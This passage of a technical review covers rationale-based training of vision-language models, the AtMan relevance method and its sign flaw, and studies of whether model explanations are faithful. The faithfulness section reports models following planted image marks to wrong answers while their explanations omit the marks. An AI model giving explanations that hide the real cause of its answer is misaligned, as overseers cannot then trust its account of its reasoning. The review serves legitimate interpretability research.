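At the time, the best-known way to train a model on human judgements was the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected good responses written by people, then had people rank the model's outputs. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) applies this kind of training to models that take images. The method first trains the model on demonstrations, then trains a second model to predict which response people prefer, and finally uses reinforcement learning to adjust the original model towards higher predicted scores.

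ILLUME needs neither the demonstrations nor the second model, which makes it much simpler. But it discards rejected rationales, so the model never learns that "the girl is lying on the grass" was a worse reason than one that nearly passed.

The method most like it, *STaR* (2022), works on text alone. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, the language model on which MAGMA was built, write a rationale followed by an answer. They trained the model on the rationales whose answers were correct, then repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and asked for a rationale leading to it. On a test of commonsense questions, the trained model scored 72.5%, about 12.5 percentage points more than GPT-J trained to answer directly, and close to the score of a model 30 times larger.

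In STaR, the rationale usually comes before the answer, so whether the answer is correct gives some evidence about the rationale. ILLUME supplies the answer first, so the critic's judgement is the only check on the rationale. Zelikman and colleagues also restarted STaR from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting. The moral trial supports this approach, since retraining from the start on all the selected rationales gave the best result.

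Brack is also the fourth author of *Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the person with a critic inside the system. The critic evaluates how useful a model's explanations are for the task, and the model trains on that feedback. The version for images and text used MAGMA and reused much of ILLUME. It raised question-answering accuracy to 85.7%, against 85.1% for ordinary training and 80.7% for no further training. This result came from a single run, and the "language model critic" was again simulated with the same ROUGE-L comparison with human explanations, so the experiment gives little evidence that a language model could evaluate the explanations. The experiments on image classifiers are stronger because they used real critic models and five runs each.

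### Later training on selected reasoning

Writing many rationales and keeping the good ones has since become common, but people now do much less of the selecting. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) sampled five to ten solutions per problem, used reward models to choose the best, and had experts review 10% of the samples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) kept a line of reasoning only if it reached the right answer and a language model judged it coherent and grounded in the image.

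That second check addresses a known weakness of self-training, where a model reaches the right answer while describing things that aren't in the picture. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) extended self-training to vision-language models in *Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection*, using a method called R3V that trains the model on both correct and flawed rationales. In *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026) tried to catch false descriptions by having the model describe the image before reasoning about it. They kept a rationale only if the answer was correct and the description matched the image, which they checked with a relative of CLIP and a text-recognition program.

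On questions about language, accuracy rose to 64.9%, compared with 50.2% for R3V and 48.8% for STaR. In the first stage of training, adding the check on the description to filtering by answer raised accuracy from 49.8% to 60.7%. The benefit was much smaller with a stronger starting model, Qwen2-VL, which reached 78.7%, compared with 76.8% after ordinary training on answers without rationales.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that showing a model the correct answer, as STaR does after a failure, can encourage shortcuts and produce poor rationales. ILLUME shows the model the correct answer for every question. A human critic could reject an invented detail by looking at the picture, but ROUGE-L compares only text.

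Other researchers use neither known answers nor human judges and have the model write its own questions about unlabelled images, which creates a new source of error. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check 500 such questions. The error rate was 24% when the model's most frequent answer served as the correct one and 18% when a model acted as judge. Errors can become more common as training continues. In VisPlay, an earlier system, the estimated accuracy of the answers treated as correct fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

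In their remedy, the model turns an image into a structured list of objects or values, and a fixed program uses the list to write a question and compute its answer. The model then confirms each fact separately. People judged 94% of the resulting answers correct. Average performance across ten benchmarks rose by 3.2 points for the smallest model, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method, and by 3.8 points after three rounds. These experiments concern answers more than rationales, but they bear on ILLUME's central choice because they show that repeated self-training can keep improving a model without human preferences, as long as the selection relies on something more dependable than the model's overall judgment.

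Work in this direction continues. *RISE* (2026) aims to control the quality and variety of self-generated questions, and *SIMIT* (2026) presents a way for a model to practise for the exact questions it is about to face, without seeing their answers.

There are also better ways to score a written reason than counting shared words. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) automatically checks whether the image supports the rationale's claims, whether the rationale adds information to the answer, and whether it fits common sense. "It is kitchen" would fail the second check. "They are standing and eating" would probably pass the first two without explaining why the animals are giraffes, so human judgement is still useful.

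None of these checks tests whether a rationale is faithful. According to *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), ordinary training on the text doesn't make a model's answer depend on its reasoning, even when the reasoning comes first.

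## Finding which parts of an input drove the output

AtMan, short for attention manipulation, produces relevance maps by weakening one part of the input at a time. It needs no training and works on transformers, the type of network behind GPT-J, MAGMA and most other language models.

### How AtMan works

In each layer of a transformer, a step called attention passes information between tokens. For the current token and each earlier one, the network computes an attention score

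$$h = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q$ is a vector derived from the current token, $k$ is one derived from the earlier token, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. Softmax converts the scores into weights, and the layer mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. If "burgers" has a high score when the model processes the last word of "Ben likes to eat burgers and", a lot of information from "burgers" goes into predicting the next word.

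To suppress token $i$, Deiseroth and colleagues multiply all its attention scores, in every layer, by the same factor before the softmax:

$$\tilde{h}_i = (1 - f)\, h_i, \qquad f = 0.9$$

The token therefore keeps a tenth of each score. Its relevance is the resulting increase in the loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output:

$$r_i = L_{\text{token } i \text{ suppressed}} - L_{\text{normal}}$$

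In the burger sentence, the loss on "fries" is normally 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. AtMan suppresses "Ben", "likes" and every other token in turn, running the model again each time. Suppressing "burgers" raises the loss to 14.2, a probability of less than one in a million, so "burgers" gets the highest relevance.

The same intervention can steer a model's output. Aleph Alpha's product documentation page *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* gives the example of a text about Lucas, who likes soccer and basketball. The model normally continues the text with Lucas playing soccer, but when the user suppresses "soccer", it continues with him playing basketball. A negative $f$ amplifies a token instead of suppressing it.

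Suppressing single tokens works badly when several of them carry the same information. A panda in a picture may cover dozens of MAGMA's 144 patches. If only one of these is suppressed, the model can still recognise the animal from the others, so the loss hardly changes and each patch looks unimportant.

AtMan therefore suppresses similar patches together. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{ik}$ between the embeddings of the chosen patch $i$ and every other patch $k$, then multiplies the attention scores of patch $k$ by

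$$\begin{cases} 1 - f s_{ik} & \text{if } s_{ik} \geq 0.7 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The chosen patch keeps a tenth of its score, a patch with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28%, and a patch with a similarity below 0.7 keeps its full score. Without this step, the maps often highlighted a patch at the edge of the picture and only occasionally the object. The step doesn't help when the same information appears in two dissimilar forms. If a panda sits beside a sign with the word "panda" on it, the model may still be able to name the animal when either one is suppressed.

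### Accuracy and cost

Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with gradient-based methods, which work backwards through the network to calculate how small changes in each part of the input would affect the output. They used two main tests. On SQuAD, GPT-J answered questions about a paragraph in which people had marked the answer. On OpenImages, MAGMA completed the sentence "This is a picture of" for 27,871 photos in which people had outlined the objects.

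Precision is the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside the marked area. If $x_i$ is the relevance of part $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 inside the area and 0 outside it, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i}$$

A map that gives every part the same relevance has a precision equal to the marked share of the input. On average, this share was about 2% on SQuAD (3.4 of 153 tokens) and 56% on OpenImages, which gives a useful baseline:

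| Test | AtMan | Best gradient-based method | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 73.7% | 72.7% | about 2% |
| OpenImages | 65.5% | 60.5% | about 56% |

On SQuAD, AtMan and the gradient-based method that Chefer and colleagues designed for transformers both find the answer very well and are almost tied. The gradient-based method is slightly ahead on recall, which is the average relevance inside the marked area as a fraction of the map's highest value. On OpenImages, AtMan has a clearer lead, but it scores less than ten points higher than a map with no information in it.

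Part of that lead may come from tuning. Deiseroth and colleagues chose $f$ and the 0.7 threshold using a sample of OpenImages, but ran the other methods largely unmodified. Tuning is less likely to explain a preliminary result on 10,000 questions from another dataset, GQA. AtMan's precision there was 52.4%, compared with 33.3% for a common gradient-based method, though its recall was slightly lower.

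AtMan's precision on OpenImages fell slightly as MAGMA grew, from 65.5% with 6 billion parameters to 64.8% with 13 billion and 63.6% with 30 billion. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complex explanations, which match human annotations less well. They also used the same settings for every size, which may have suited the smallest model best.

AtMan's main practical advantage is its low memory use. Gradient-based methods work backwards through a run, so they have to store intermediate results from all of it. AtMan needed about as much memory as an ordinary run, while Chefer and colleagues' gradient-based method needed more than twice as much. AtMan could explain a model with 34 billion parameters within 80 GB, where the other method ran out of memory. In the code released by Deiseroth and colleagues, the AtMan example for MAGMA needs one consumer graphics card, while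 the gradient-based examples need a data-centre processor.

Explaining a whole picture with AtMan takes 144 extra runs of the model, or one to three seconds in total, about ten times as long as the gradient-based method. The runs are independent, so a company with spare processors can do them all at once. For documents, AtMan can suppress whole clauses instead of single tokens, which reduced the number of runs for a 500-token employment contract to about 50.

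### Whether the maps are faithful

These tests measure agreement with human annotations. If a model recognised pandas by the bamboo around them, a faithful map would highlight the bamboo and score badly, because the annotators outlined the panda. A method that always highlighted the most prominent animal would score well regardless of how the model worked. This is less of a problem on SQuAD, where the model usually needs the marked passage to answer correctly. A more direct test, which Deiseroth and colleagues do not report, would delete each method's highest-ranked parts from the input itself and compare how much the output changed.

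They defend AtMan on the grounds that it shows which inputs change the model's output, even if the result isn't what people expect. This is a strength, since every relevance score measures an actual effect on the output. But that effect comes from one particular intervention, which doesn't always weaken the token under the published formula.

Attention scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 moves it up towards zero. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −2, and suppose AtMan tries to suppress the third:

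| Change to the third token | Its new score | Its share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 1.6% |
| Multiply the score by 0.1 | −0.2 | 8.9% |
| Add log 0.1 to the score | −4.3 | 0.2% |

If the model nearly ignored a token, the multiplication makes that token more than five times as influential. A token may have positive scores in some layers and negative ones in others, so its relevance can combine real suppression with accidental amplification.

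In an appendix, Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a token with a score of zero still receives attention. Instead of multiplying, they tried adding a logarithm (last row), which reduces the token's share whatever the sign of its score. This worked slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed single tokens and slightly worse when they suppressed similar patches together. The small differences suggest that the problem had little effect on the benchmark results, although it could still distort individual maps.

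Aleph Alpha's commercial version avoids the sign problem by default by adding the logarithm of 0.1 to the scores, according to *Explanation*, the reference page for the company's explanation service. An optional setting multiplies the scores instead, but first adjusts them by the lowest score in the row, apparently to remove negative values. The 2023 paper doesn't mention this adjustment, so it is unclear whether the code behind its experiments made one. The sign problem is therefore a flaw in the published formula, but not necessarily in the method as people use it.

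### Whether written rationales are faithful

Two of AtMan's creators have since applied the idea to written reasoning. In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) suppressed attention to a text model's reasoning and measured how much of that attention they had to restore to recover the correct answer. They rewarded the model for reasoning that its answers depended on. On school mathematics problems, its reasoning became 44% shorter. The share of problems it solved in at least one of four attempts barely changed (89.6%, against 90.0% without this reward).

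Höth and colleagues say that reasoning must influence the answer to be faithful, but that this influence is not enough, because the reasoning can still misdescribe how the model reached the answer. They have not yet tested whether their training makes reasoning more faithful.

Vision-language models often fail to meet even the necessary condition. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models that include visual information in their reasoning and found that corrupting that information barely changed the accuracy of their answers.

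Other researchers alter the input and check whether the model's stated reason reflects the change. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) edited images by adding marks that pointed to a wrong answer. In one scene, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided shape purple. With the marks added, it called the shape red and didn't mention the marks in its reasoning.

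They tested the model on 50 such scenes that it had answered correctly without marks. It followed the marks to the wrong answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of these its explanation did not mention the marks. The researchers had changed nothing else, so the marks almost certainly caused the errors, which means these 40 explanations omitted the main cause of the answer.

When the researchers added a written hint towards the same wrong answer, the model acknowledged cues more often, but its answers got worse. It chose the wrong answer in 49 scenes and mentioned at least one of the two cues in 43 of them. Only eight explanations mentioned the marks in the image. In another comparison on 40 scenes, the researchers asked the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues. Errors with no mention of a cue fell from six to zero, but the model still gave the wrong answer in 39 scenes.

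These are small tests on artificial scenes, and the results vary between models. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, followed the marks in only eight of 48 scenes and mentioned them in six of those eight.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test with ordinary photos. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, in about 5,300 examples. They measured how far the removal shifted a model's answer probabilities and checked whether its explanation mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when its removal has a large effect. The correlations below are averages over eight models:

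| Dataset | Explanation written after the answer | Explanation written before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SNLI-VE | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The explanations track the evidence, but only weakly. Some of the weakness comes from the measurement, since a yes-or-no record of mentions is crude, and about one in eight edits or their descriptions was wrong in a sample the researchers checked. Passing photos through the editor without removing anything also shifted one model's answers, by 36% as much as a removal did when the model answered first and 57% as much when it reasoned first.

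The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than the absolute values, because explanations written after the answer did better for every model on both datasets. Their advantage is surprising, since only reasoning written before the answer can influence it. Perhaps a model can more easily pick out the objects connected with an answer once it has chosen that answer. ILLUME's rationales also come after an answer, but the model is given that answer and might not have chosen it.

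Training models on rationales can also make their rationales read better while weakening the connection to the evidence. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares four vision-language models before and after such training. Their average score for how well the rationales were grounded in the image rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, but their score for sensitivity to changes in the visual evidence relevant to those rationales fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. ILLUME's training loop is different but carries a similar risk, because its critic judges only whether a reason fits.

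### Brack's later interpretability papers

Brack is third author of two later papers on the inner workings of text models. *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect and steer concepts such as toxicity before a model writes its output. The same group developed the idea further in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025). Both papers use sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a model's internal vectors into a long list of features, only a small share of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept, a property called monosemanticity. The 2025 paper introduces a score for this property, which is high when one feature detects a concept accurately, removing that feature makes detection much worse, and adding others helps little. On Llama 3 8B, training the autoencoder with labelled examples raised the average score for toxicity,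 Shakespearean style and private information from 0.27 to 0.52. Some improvement was likely, because the labels covered the same concepts that the score tests. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that researchers use several criteria for monosemanticity, and that a feature can meet one and fail another.
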